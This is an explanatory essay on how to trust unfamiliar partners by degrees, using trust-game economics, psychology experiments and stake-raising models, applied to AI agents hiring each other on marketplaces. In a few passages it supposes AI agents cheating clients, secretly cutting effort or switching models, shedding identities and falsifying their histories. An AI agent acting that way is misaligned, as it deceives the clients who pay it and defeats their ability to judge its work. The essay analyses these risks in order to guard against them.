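# Trusting new partners by degrees, and rewarding those who prove trustworthy

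## What trusting a stranger involves

Economists who study exchange use "trust" to mean accepting a possible loss in the expectation that another party will not cause it. The party taking the risk is the trustor, and the party it relies on is the trustee. People and firms trust strangers all the time, such as when they pay a builder a deposit or ship goods to a new customer on credit. Much of contract law, banking and online retail exists to make such risks bearable. The same problem now arises between computer programs that hire one another.

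Suppose a small importer uses an AI agent, a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions. The agent needs 200 supplier contracts translated from Vietnamese into English by tomorrow morning. It finds another agent on a marketplace that offers to do the job for $60, paid in advance. Neither the importer nor its agent has dealt with this seller before. They can read the offer and a short profile, but they can't tell which model does the translating, who runs it, or whether anyone will do the work after being paid. Their stake, the amount they could lose in this one deal, is the $60 plus whatever a mistranslated clause costs them later.

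The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a market like this on 30 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Agents there hire each other and settle payments on their own, using OKX's earlier technology for giving agents digital wallets and persistent identities. Smaller sites had opened a few months before. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025, since revised to cover these smaller sites), Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar compare them with freelance platforms such as Upwork and judge them more fragile. New agents can join easily, the sites verify little, and reputation systems are new, so clients struggle to identify reliable agents that don't yet have a substantial work history.

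An agent does not have to delegate a task to a stranger. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), it can instead do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, or return to an outside agent that has already earned its trust. A stranger is worth the added risk when it is cheaper, faster or better than all of these alternatives.

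### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reduced this situation to a game for two players. They called it the investment game; most later researchers call it the trust game. Each player starts with $10. The trustor sends the trustee any amount *x*, from nothing to the full $10, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee sees what has arrived and sends back any amount *y*, from nothing to the whole tripled sum. Then the game ends. In the notation of *Aging and wisdom*, an article on age and decision making, the trustor finishes with 10 − *x* + *y* dollars and the trustee with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. (In many later versions the trustee starts with nothing, which changes the totals and leaves the incentives alone.)

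The worked example in EconPort's *Investment Game* shows that if the trustor sends all $10, the trustor is left with $0 and the trustee has $40. If the trustee then sends back $15, they finish with $15 and $25, both more than the $10 they each started with. But the trustee can also keep all $40 and leave the trustor with nothing. The tripling represents the gain from trade, which exists here because English contracts are worth more to the importer than they cost the translator to produce.

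A selfish trustee keeps whatever it receives, because no further move follows and returning money would gain it nothing. A trustor who foresees this knows that *y* will be zero and that sending *x* will leave it with 10 − *x*, so its best choice is to send nothing. Both players then end with $10, a joint total of $20 when $40 was possible. Game theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last move to the first, backward induction.

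The trustor gains only if *y* is larger than *x*. When the amount sent is tripled, this means the trustee must return more than a third of what it received. *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, a study of repeated trust games, therefore defines betrayal as returning less than the amount sent. By that standard, a trustee who receives $30 and returns $8 has betrayed the trustor, who sent $10.

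In the prisoner's dilemma, which is similar to the trust game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, so both take a risk. With one common set of payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Two agents that swap encrypted files are in this position if neither can open the other's file until the swap is over. Hiring more often resembles the trust game, and the order of payment determines who the trustor is. A client that pays in advance is the trustor, but if it pays only after delivery, the translator is, because it may do the work and not be paid.

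The trust game also helps to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and reputation, which ordinary speech runs together. Trust is the trustor's act of sending money. Trustworthiness is the trustee's disposition to honour that trust when betraying it would pay. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measures it as the share of the multiplied sum that the trustee returns, which in the round above is $15 out of $30, or 0.5. Reputation is what others can learn about a party's past conduct, and a single anonymous round provides no such information.

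Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents between reputation, which is a public history, and trust, which is a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the task. An agent with an excellent record may still fall short of the threshold for moving a company's savings. A good record can also mislead, since an agent may have earned it by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Tomašev and colleagues treat trust as a degree of belief in the other party, whereas the economists' trust game treats it as the act of taking the risk. A person can have the belief without taking the risk, or take the risk without the belief. For example, a client may gamble a dollar on a seller it thinks is probably dishonest but refuse to gamble a million on one it thinks is probably honest.

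### Ability, willingness and identity

The importer's agent needs to know whether the translator can do the job, whether it will, and whether it is the party it claims to be. These are separate questions, and what settles one may not help with the others. A sample page tests ability, but the translator can take care over the sample and none over the other 199 contracts. The threat of a penalty may make a careless translator take more care, but it will not help one whose model reads Vietnamese badly. Neither the sample nor the threat is much use if a different party then takes over the account.

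Economists have long distinguished two problems that hidden information causes in markets. Adverse selection arises before a deal, when clients cannot tell good sellers from bad and so offer a price suited to an average one, which may drive the best sellers away. Moral hazard arises after a deal, when the client cannot watch the hired party, who can then skimp or overcharge. Ability is the usual example of a hidden trait, but dishonesty can be one too, and cheats will be drawn to a market where clients cannot recognise them.

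Chiu and colleagues expect adverse selection to be a serious problem for newly launched AI agents. Developers can run benchmark tests on an agent before it has any customers, but the scores are an imperfect guide to how it will do on real work. They are less sure about moral hazard. They write that it is still disputed whether an AI agent would cheat for its own gain, but that flaws in its training or a wish to save on computing costs could produce the same result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes a further difficulty, which is that the agent chooses both its tools and how hard to work, and the client can't see either choice. The translator might send the difficult contracts to a strong model and the rest to a cheap one, and the client would see only 200 finished documents.

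If 30 of those documents are garbled, the client may be unable to tell whether the model was too weak, the owner was saving money, or an impostor did the work. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a defect of current delegation between agents, where so little of the execution is visible that incompetence and malice look alike.

The question of willingness still matters when the trustee is a machine. Whatever goes on inside the model, the translator's owner wants money and decides what the agent tries to do. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in open markets to act for many different people and organisations whose objectives the client does not know. Yan and colleagues report that research on trust in AI has mostly set willingness aside. It holds that trust in a person involves beliefs about that person's intentions and goodwill, while trust in an AI system mainly concerns its ability and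 reliability, on the assumption that it has no intentions to judge. They think this assumption is increasingly outdated, given the social abilities of recent models.

Identity is the easiest of the three to overlook, because states established it for people long ago. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe it as a legal invention that came with the growth of trade and cities, when people began dealing with others beyond the locals they knew well. In the fourth century BCE, the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects to tax and conscript them. In ancient Athens, a man needed registered citizenship before he could go to court over a contract. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued, and the fact that they can be sued is part of why others are willing to sign contracts with them.

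Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system for AI agents in 2025. Developers have begun to supply parts of one, such as ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that includes a registry of agent identities. But *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that an identity on an open blockchain need not be linked to any verified person or company. Someone dealing with an agent can use the identity to confirm that the same account is acting as before, but not to find out whom to sue.

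### What can make honesty pay

Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to remove every outside reason for honesty. The players met once, could not make binding promises or punish each other, and made their decisions completely anonymously. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first movers still sent money. Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour. To avoid relying on reciprocity, a market can restore what the experiment removed: future dealings with the same partner, news of a person's conduct reaching other partners, and penalties or safeguards.

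Future dealings can deter betrayal because a trustee who keeps the money loses what it would have gained in later rounds. Suppose the trustor in the earlier example sends $10 every round until the trustee fails to send back $15, and then never sends anything again. An honest trustee gains $15 a round, while a dishonest one gains $30 once. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, the honest trustee can expect 15/(1 − *δ*) in total, which exceeds $30 when *δ* is above one half. So even a selfish trustee will return the money if another round is more likely than not.

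However, the players must not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is the tenth, a selfish trustee will keep everything sent in that round, so the trustor will send nothing, and the ninth becomes the last round that matters. The same reasoning then rules out trust in the ninth round, the eighth and every earlier one.

A translator that never expects to deal with the importer again may still expect other clients. If those clients will hear about any cheating, the translator faces the same calculation as before, except that other trustors play the later rounds. Gatta and colleagues treat a reputation as a form of capital, worth the future business it attracts, and the agent in their model weighs that value against what it could gain immediately by cheating. This only works if other clients hear about the cheating and can tell who did it. Clients who hear that a translator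 ran off with $60 can't use that information if they don't recognise the translator under a new name.

Penalties can work even when the parties will deal with each other only once. A selfish trustee who could keep $15 it owes will return the money if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that someone proves the breach, exceeds $15. If that chance is one half, the penalty must exceed $30. Safeguards instead limit what the trustee can take. For example, a third party can hold the payment until the client accepts the work. Established platforms combine several such measures. Gatta and colleagues mention verified payment details, transaction histories kept by the operator, suspension and exclusion, and sometimes legal liability.

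Protections such as deposits make trustworthiness harder to observe. If a translator delivers because it would otherwise forfeit a large deposit, the client learns that it can translate and that it responds to deposits, but not what it would do without one. The client needs to know that before relaxing the terms.

### What differs when the trustee is an AI agent

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a blockchain-based market. It assumes that nobody can shame an AI agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it, so it relies on cryptographic proof of who did what and on contracts enforced automatically by code. The assumption is fair for the program itself but leaves out the owner, whom a court can fine if the client can identify them.

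Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways the law could make someone or something pay for an agent's actions. One is to register every agent to a person or firm that is responsible for it, though the law seldom holds people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control. The other is to make the agent itself a legal person, as the law did with corporations. The agent would then need to own assets that a court could seize.

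It matters more to anyone who deals with these agents that an owner can easily copy, rename or alter them. Chiu and colleagues observe that copying lets one successful agent work for many clients at once. Agents also finish jobs faster than people do. A client may therefore have much more evidence about an agent after a month than it would have about a human freelancer. But an owner can also present a hundred copies of one agent as a hundred independent sellers.

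Any threat that depends on a party's name is weaker if that party can take a new one. A conventional business that cheats its customers may face lawsuits, exclusion from a platform and a lasting bad record. But Gatta and colleagues argue that the owner of an agent on an open network may be able to abandon the agent's identity and start another at relatively low cost.

The owner of an agent can swap its underlying model or rewrite its instructions between jobs without changing its name. The agent's record then describes a program that no longer exists. This can happen without bad intent, as when the owner makes a routine switch to a cheaper model. The problem rarely arises with people, because their habits change slowly enough that last year's conduct is some guide to this year's.

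AI agents are in one respect easier to trust than people, because a partner can sometimes inspect how they work. Hadfield and Koh note that agents might read each other's source code and decide how to act based on it, which in theory can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If payments are made on a public blockchain, anyone can also look up past transactions.

Both kinds of inspection have limits. The readable code of such an agent surrounds a neural network of perhaps hundreds of billions of numbers, whose workings are still largely unknown. The code may therefore show the agent's instructions and tools, but not what the model will do with them. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their histories unless a robust system keeps the records. The importer's agent might be able to confirm that the translator's account has been paid for 500 earlier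 jobs, but this would not show whether the model that did those jobs is the one that will read the contracts tonight.

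## Deciding whether to take the first risk

The importer cannot know whether the translator will deliver, but paying first is worth the risk if the probability that the translator is trustworthy is high enough. The importer's break-even belief is the lowest probability at which the risk is worthwhile.

### The break-even belief

To calculate the minimum probability of trustworthiness that justifies the risk, a trustor needs three payoffs: what it gets if it refuses to deal, if the trustee honours its trust, and if the trustee betrays it. In the experiment in *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021), these were 24, 56 and 0 points. If *p* is the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, trusting yields 56*p* points on average, which exceeds the 24 points from refusing when *p* is above 24/56, or about 43%.

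For any other payoffs, the trustor's break-even belief is the amount it would lose from betrayal, compared with refusing, divided by the difference between its best and worst outcomes. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) uses the same ratio to measure how risky a trust game is. Suppose the importer pays $60 for translated contracts that are worth $100 to it. It gains $40 if the translator delivers and loses $60 if not, so its break-even belief is 60/100, or 60%. At a price of $30, it would be 30%.

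### Why a continuing relationship lowers the bar

Most firms that try a new supplier hope to use it again. Suppose that each round is worth 0.75 times as much as the one before, perhaps because there is a 75% chance that the relationship lasts another round. A trustor that always refuses to deal gets 24 points a round, which adds up to 24/(1 − 0.75) = 96. A trustor that deals with an honest partner gets 56 a round, or 224 in total. A trustor that deals with a cheat gets nothing in the first round, then refuses from then on and gets 24 a round, for a total of 0.75 × 96 = 72.

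If *μ* is the probability that the partner is honest, trusting and refusing are equally good when

(1 − *μ*)72 + 224*μ* = 96

which gives *μ* = 24/152, or 15.8%. The bar is lower because a cheat can take the 24 points only once, while an honest partner brings an extra 32 points in every round. In a single dealing the trustor weighs a loss of 24 against a gain of 32. In the longer relationship it weighs the same loss against a gain of 128.

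This depends on the trustor stopping after a betrayal. If it kept trusting the cheat, it would get 0 in every round, the equation would become 224*μ* = 96, and the answer would be 43% again. The whole fall from 43% to 16% therefore comes from the trustor being able to act on what it learns in the first dealing. At a belief of 30%, for example, the first dealing loses an average of 7.2 points compared with refusing, but learning which partners are worth keeping adds an average of 28.8 points in later rounds.

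The calculation assumes that a cheat betrays at the first opportunity, but a more patient one might behave well for a while. This would not harm the trustor if the stake stayed constant, since the trustor would collect 56 points before losing anything, but it becomes dangerous when the stakes rise over time.

Kartal and colleagues also used two less favourable sets of payoffs, one with a heavier loss from betrayal and one with a smaller gain from cooperation. Both raise the bar considerably:

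| Refuse | Trust honoured | Trust betrayed | Break-even belief, one dealing | Break-even belief, continuing relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 56 | 0 | 43% | 16% |
| 24 | 56 | −20 | 58% | 26% |
| 24 | 36 | 0 | 67% | 33% |

### The mistake that goes unnoticed

A trustor can err by trusting a cheat or by refusing an honest partner. With the original payoffs, it loses 24 points by trusting a cheat. By refusing an honest partner, it loses 32 points in a single dealing and 128 in a continuing relationship, more than five times the loss from trusting a cheat.

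Yet people usually notice only the less harmful mistake, which is trusting a cheat. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues point out in *Trust as a personal resource* that someone who trusts a cheat often finds out, and may remember it for a long time. But someone who turns away an honest partner usually never learns what that partner would have done. People who are too optimistic therefore tend to correct their beliefs, because they keep dealing and see the results. A pessimist whose belief starts below the break-even point never deals, and so never gets evidence that the belief is wrong.

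The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found such pessimism in two studies published in 2009. In the American version, the trustor could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner. If the trustor gave it away, the $5 became $20, and the partner either returned $10 or kept everything. Giving the money away would therefore break even, on average, if the chance of getting $10 back was 50%. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reports that participants put that chance at 45% on average in one study and 59% in the other. In fact, 79% and 90% of partners returned the $10.

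Fetchenhauer and colleagues report similar results from many later games with children and adults in the United States and Europe. They also played the game in 51 seminars for senior managers at an international bank, and in every seminar the managers underestimated their colleagues' trustworthiness by at least 15%. People also seem too pessimistic about honesty in other settings. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes a survey of 285 professional managers, who predicted that 55% of people would lie in a die-rolling game, 25 percentage points more than actually did.

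In 2010 Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether one-sided feedback could explain the pessimism. Participants watched 56 short videos of people who had already played as trustees, and decided after each whether to trust that person with €7.50. As in the earlier game, the money quadrupled and an honest trustee returned half. One group never learned what the trustees had done, a second learned it only for the people they had trusted, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it every time.

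According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, the 120 participants thought that 52% of the people in the videos could be trusted, when the true figure was 80%. Those who saw every result raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money about 70% of the time. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that participants in the other two groups failed to notice that they had been too sceptical. Carelessness does not seem to explain the low estimates, since participants underestimated trustworthiness even when they had a financial reason to be accurate, according to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Trusting every person in the videos would have earned a participant an average of €12 each time, compared with €7.50 for refusing.

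A trustor can reduce this bias by finding out what happened to the offers it refused. The importer could ask other firms how the translators it rejected had performed for them, or hire a few rejected candidates for cheap jobs to check its judgement.

### What people do in trust games

The participants in the 2009 studies were pessimistic, but 64% handed over the money in one study and 56% in the other. They said they would want a 62% or 75% chance of winning before they took an equivalent bet in a lottery, and by that standard only 30% should have trusted their partner. Dunning and colleagues attribute the difference to a social norm. They argue that people are reluctant to insult a stranger by refusing, which would suggest that the stranger is dishonest.

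Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told students their exact chance of success, either 46% or 80%. In a lottery, 29% gambled at the lower odds and 78% at the higher. The odds made significantly less difference when students were deciding whether to trust a person. When the chance of success was 46%, more students took the risk on a person than on the lottery.

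An earlier experiment by the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser had suggested the opposite. Their participants could keep $10 or take a risk that would leave them with either $15 or $8, so the risk would break even at a 29% chance of getting $15. Asked for the lowest chance they would accept, participants said 37% when a lottery decided the outcome and 54% when another person did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that being betrayed hurts more than being unlucky. Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both results are right, because people who set their terms in advance can guard against betrayal, while people deciding directly about a particular person don't want to show distrust.

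If so, firms may be more cautious than individuals. A company that writes a purchasing rule, or gives one to an AI agent, sets its terms in advance, without facing someone it might offend. The norm that offsets people's pessimism would then have little effect. Dunning and colleagues cite some support for this in research showing that people trust less when they discuss the decision as a group, and miss out on gains as a result.

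Trusting does not always pay, however. In the original investment game of Berg and colleagues, trustors sent an average of $5.16 of their $10 and, EconPort reports, ended up 50 cents worse off on average than if they had sent nothing. Trustees varied widely. Of the 28 who were sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the trustor had sent. Berg and colleagues then showed these results to a new group before it played. The new trustors sent about the same amount, $5.36, but made an average profit of $1.10 because trustees returned more.

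Later studies have produced broadly similar figures. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 versions of the investment game with more than 23,000 participants. Trustors sent half their money on average, according to *The determinants of trust*. It also reports that in large representative samples from six rich countries, trustors sent 6 units out of 10 and trustees returned 34% of what was available to them. *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts*, a study based on field experiments, gives the usual range for returns as 30% to 40%. Trustors break even when trustees return a third, so the typical trustor gets roughly their money back. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that trustors have lost money on average in many experiments, and would be making bad investments if profit were their only aim.

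These modest returns are compatible with the 79% and 90% honesty rates in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's studies, because the trustees in those studies could only split the money evenly or return nothing. A trustee who can return any amount may choose one that feels decent but leaves the trustor with a small loss. The importer should therefore be wary of applying an honesty rate from one kind of deal to another, since a translator that would never take the money and deliver nothing might still do a hasty job.

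It also helps to look at what the other side would gain by cheating, which people tend to neglect. Evans and Krueger had 57 students play 24 trust games with different payoffs, and in some sessions hid the payoffs in boxes that the students had to open. Students left at least one box about the trustee's temptation unopened in 31% of games, compared with 15% for boxes about their own risk. But temptation strongly predicted whether trustees would return the money. In a second experiment, held online, trustors expected 46% of trustees to honour their trust and 51% did, a much smaller gap than in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's studies. Evans and Krueger concluded that people trust too much when honesty is unlikely and too little when it is likely.

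They measure temptation as the extra money a trustee gets by cheating, divided by the total it gets by cheating. If the translation costs an AI translator $5 in computing, cheating raises its profit from $55 to $60, so the temptation is 5/60, or 8%. For a human translator whose time is worth $50, the temptation would be 83%. The importer might reasonably worry less about a capable AI translator refusing to do the job than about a fraudster that could never have done it.

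### Yamagishi's case for general trust

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people who expect good of others, even before knowing anything about them, find opportunities that wary people miss. Someone who deals only with familiar partners is fairly safe, but gives up better offers from outside that circle. In Yamagishi's account, as Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe it, trusting people spend more time dealing with others, so they learn to recognise signs of dishonesty and discover that many people are honest. They should therefore judge character better than cynics do, contrary to the popular belief that they are gullible.

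Some evidence supports this. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) compared cynicism with competence in about 200,000 people across 30 countries. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical*, cynics did worse on tests of cognitive ability and mathematics, and they are also worse at spotting liars. Studies that followed people in the United States and Germany for up to nine years found that more trusting people later earned more, even after allowing for education and previous income. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite these studies, along with a 2025 study that found no significant effect.

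But the causation could run the other way. Capable people may be more willing to trust because they can spot a cheat or recover from a loss. The benefits also depend on the society. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that trust goes with rising income in societies where homicide is rare and people are willing to give to those in need, but not in societies with the opposite traits.

In *The Right Amount of Trust*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso offer a more direct challenge. They find that too much trust also costs people money. Highly trustworthy people assume that others are trustworthy too, so they take too many risks and are cheated more often. Very untrustworthy people assume that others are also untrustworthy, so they pass up profitable deals. Both groups do less well than people near the average, and the loss at either extreme is comparable to the income lost by not going to college. Banks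 and sellers of second-hand goods also cheat trusting people more often. Yamagishi seems to be right that trust brings more opportunities, but whether they are worth taking depends on how many of the people offering them are honest, so people profit most when they judge this accurately.

### When to be more cautious

A trustor does better to estimate a stranger's honesty as accurately as possible and demand better odds only where the possible loss is large. Some psychologists defend pessimism about strangers as a way of avoiding serious mistakes, a view that Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* sums up as "better safe than sorry". Pessimism makes sense when betrayal would do great harm, but applied generally it also rules out deals in which there is little to lose.

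The $60 fee may be the smaller part of the importer's stake. If a mistranslated clause could cost it another $5,000, the importer would risk losing $5,060 to gain $40, and its break-even belief would rise from 60% to 99%. With the same discount factor of 0.75, the prospect of many later jobs would lower this only to 97%.

A loss can also leave the trustor unable to deal with anyone. The figure of 15.8% holds only if a betrayed trustor goes back to earning 24 points a round. If the betrayal bankrupts it, it earns nothing from then on, and the break-even belief returns to 43%. The same happens if the trustor never discovers the betrayal and keeps hiring the cheat. An importer that can't read Vietnamese may not notice a bad translation until a dispute arises two years later, so one apparently successful job would be weak evidence that the translator is trustworthy.

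Honesty rates from experiments are also a poor guide to an open marketplace. The participants were mostly students and employees, few of whom can have joined a study in order to steal. A marketplace attracts cheats, who may each run many accounts, so the share of dishonest sellers could be far higher than the 10% or 21% in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's studies.

Using AI agents is another reason for caution, because many copies may follow the same policy. When one human buyer misjudges a seller, others may not, but if 1,000 importers use copies of one purchasing agent, an offer that fools one copy will probably fool them all. With the payoffs above, the copies could lose 24,000 points before any of them saw a result. The average loss per deal would be no higher than for a single buyer, but the losses would all come at once, which could ruin an insurer or agent developer that had promised to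 cover them.

Copies can also risk less when learning about a new seller if they share what they find. One copy could hire the seller while the other 999 wait, so that only 24 points are at risk. If the seller cheats, the others can avoid it, and if it delivers, they all have some evidence in its favour. But the seller may treat the first copy well to cheat the rest later, so the others should not all hire it at once after a single good result.

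## Raising the stakes step by step

A trustor that is unsure about a stranger can offer a small deal first, then a larger one each time the partner honours the last. Economists call this starting small, or gradualism. Importers place trial orders, and microcredit lenders make a very small first loan and increase the amount after each repayment. The small first stake limits what the trustor can lose. It may also expose a cheat early, because one that wants quick money will take the small sum and disappear before the trustor offers more.

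A cheat who expects larger deals may honour the small ones until the sum is worth stealing. How much starting small helps therefore depends on how much the trusting partner risks at each step and how quickly the stakes rise.

### What one small test is worth

In the experiment by Kartal and colleagues, trustors could refuse and get 24 points, or trust in full and get 56 points if the trustee honoured their trust and 0 if not. Some trustors could also choose a low stake, which gave them 32 points if the trustee honoured it and 20 if not. Compared with refusing, they lost 4 points if betrayed at the low stake, instead of 24 at full trust.

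Suppose the trustor tests its partner once at the low stake, moves to the high stake if the partner passes, and refuses for good after any betrayal. As before, each round is worth 0.75 times as much as the one before it, so refusing throughout is worth 96 points. An honest partner brings 32 points in the test and 56 in every later round, or 32 + 0.75 × 224 = 200 in total. A cheat that betrays in the test leaves the trustor with 20 points and then 24 a round, or 20 + 72 = 92. If *μ* is the probability that the partner is honest, testing and refusing are equally good when

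(1 − *μ*)92 + 200*μ* = 96

which gives *μ* = 4/108, or 3.7%. Without the test, the break-even belief was 15.8%.

A cheat may instead honour the test and betray at the high stake. The trustor then gets 32 points, then nothing, then 24 a round from the third round on, which is worth 0.75² × 96 = 54. The total is 86, and the equation becomes

(1 − *μ*)86 + 200*μ* = 96

so *μ* = 10/114, or 8.8%. The test still helps, because the cheat has to behave honestly for one round first, and the big loss comes a round later, when it counts for less.

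The experiment also had a medium stake, worth 44 points if honoured and 12 if betrayed, so a trustor could move from low to medium to high. If a cheat waits for the high stake before betraying, the trustor collects 32 + 33 + 0 + 40.5 = 105.5 points, more than the 96 it would get by refusing throughout. If the cheat betrays at the medium stake, the trustor gets 95, one point less than by refusing.

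If the partner is honest, the trustor gives up 24 points in the first round by choosing the low stake over the high one. If cheats always betray at the first opportunity, the trustor can expect 92 + 108*μ* points with one low test, 84 + 128*μ* with one medium test, and 72 + 152*μ* with no test. The trustor does best to start at the low stake if it puts the chance of honesty below 40%, at the medium stake between 40% and 50%, and at the high stake above 50%.

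### How quickly the stakes can rise

In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson (1999) modelled partners who set the stakes together and then each decide whether to cooperate or betray. He showed that two honest partners can always reach cooperation, however suspicious of each other they are at the start, if the stakes begin low enough and grow over time.

The test calculation suggests why stakes that start very small need to rise slowly. With a test a tenth the size of the low stake, the trustor would lose only 0.4 points if the cheat betrayed at once, and the break-even belief would fall to 0.4%. But few cheats would bother to steal so little with a large deal due in the next round. If the cheat waits, and the trustor goes straight from the tiny test to the high stake, the break-even belief is 15.1%, hardly better than with no test.

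In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) worked out how slowly to raise the stakes. In their model, a principal chooses the size of a project in each period, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. All gains and losses are proportional to the project's size, and a betrayal ends the relationship. Agents differ in how much they would gain from betraying, and only the agent knows that amount. Some would gain less from betraying than from cooperating permanently, so they can be reliable partners. The others will betray sooner or later, and the principal wants them to betray while the project is small.

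Suppose one of these others earns $5 by honouring a $100 stake and $100 by stealing it, and values next month's money at 90% of this month's. Stealing now brings $100. Waiting a month to steal brings $5 plus 90% of next month's stake, which is more than $100 if that stake is above about $106. To make this cheat steal now, the trustor must therefore raise the stake by less than 6% a month. A cheat who earned only $2 by honouring the stake would steal at once even if the stake were going to rise by 8%. Cheats with relatively more to gain from betrayal are in effect less patient, so raising the stake steadily exposes them first.

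The trustor may find it hard to keep to such a schedule. After a few honest rounds it trusts its partner more and wants to raise the stakes early, and a cheat that foresees this will wait until then to cheat. Hua and Watson therefore looked for plans that the trustor would not want to change midway. Even under that restriction, the relationship starts small and grows gradually to full size, and cooperation remains possible whatever the mix of honest partners and cheats. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that the stakes rise faster when both sides are unsure of each other than when only one is. Watson's model also separates honest partners from cheats faster when the partners commit to a schedule than when they can renegotiate it. A firm may therefore learn about its suppliers sooner if it writes its schedule into a purchasing rule that nobody can override.

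Where the stakes can't rise by small amounts, the trustor can make the timing of the increase uncertain. In Kartal and colleagues' game, trustees valued each round at half the one before. A trustee that betrayed at the low stake got 57 points: 42 immediately and 15 for all the later rounds in which the trustor refused to deal. If the medium stake was certain to come next, a trustee that honoured the low stake and then betrayed got 22 points plus half of 87 (72 + 15), or 65.5, so it would wait to betray. But if the trustor repeated the low stake 79% of the time before moving up, waiting was worth no more than betraying at once.

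In the resulting equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan, cheats betray the first small stake with probability 8/11, so honouring it is evidence of honesty. A trustor that starts out 12.5% confident that its partner is honest should raise that to 34% after the partner honours the first stake. If every cheat honoured it too, the trustor should stay at 12.5%.

### Why a slow start discourages leaving

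In a large market, a cheat can take one client's money and move on to the next. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied a community where people meet at random, know nothing about each other's past, and may leave a partner at any time. Cooperation can survive there if every new relationship begins with a testing phase, because a cheat who leaves has to go through testing again with the next partner.

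For example, a seller might earn $10 a week by serving a client honestly and $15 in a week when it cheats one. If every new client offers a full contract immediately, the seller can cheat a different client each week and earn $15 every time. If all new clients instead insist on a trial week at a fifth of the size, an honest seller earns $2 that week and a cheating seller earns $3. A seller that serves out each trial and cheats in the second week then averages $8.50 a week, and one that cheats in every trial earns $3. Both earn less than the $10 a week a seller makes by staying with one client.

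The trial week costs an honest seller $8, so two honest parties who meet would like to skip it. If every pair did so, cheats could again move from client to client at no cost. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes the poor early returns as a kind of bond that each side pays to start a relationship, and shows that the temptation to waive it disappears when new partners are unsure enough how much the other cares about the future. Ghosh and Ray reach a similar and rather surprising conclusion, which is that the presence of short-sighted people makes cooperation possible. They give everyone else a reason to start cautiously, and this caution makes it expensive to leave. (Charging newcomers some form of dues may have the same effect with less waste.)

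### Testing gradual trust in the laboratory

These models suggest that people should start small with strangers, but they don't show that people do, or that doing so leaves both sides better off. Hua and Watson cite two experiments with encouraging results. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let players choose the stakes in a two-round prisoner's dilemma, and the players started small to achieve cooperation. Ye and colleagues (2020) varied the stakes in a group game and found more cooperation when the stakes started low and rose gradually.

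Kartal and colleagues added a comparison with trustors who could not start small. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In the gradual game, trustors could choose no trust or a low, medium or high stake in each round. In the all-or-nothing game, they could choose only no trust or the high stake. Each relationship had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, so relationships lasted four rounds on average. When a relationship ended, participants met new partners. Each session had eight trustors and eight trustees. Participants knew that one trustee was a computer that always honoured trust.

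The researchers ran both games under four sets of conditions. The first used the payoffs above. The second used the heavier loss described earlier and, to match, left the trustor with 4 points instead of 12 after a betrayal at the medium stake. The third used the smaller gain described earlier and, to match, paid 28 and 32 points instead of 32 and 44 for honoured low and medium stakes. The fourth kept the smaller gains and replaced three of the human trustees with computers that always betrayed, again with the participants' knowledge.

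The table shows the share of human trustees who had to be honest for full trust to be profitable in the all-or-nothing game, and how much the two sides earned together. The earnings are scaled so that 0 is the payoff from never trusting and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation in every round.

| Conditions | Honest share needed | Joint payoff, gradual game | Joint payoff, all-or-nothing game |
|---|---|---|---|
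| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Greater loss from betrayal | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from cooperation | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, three computers that betray | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

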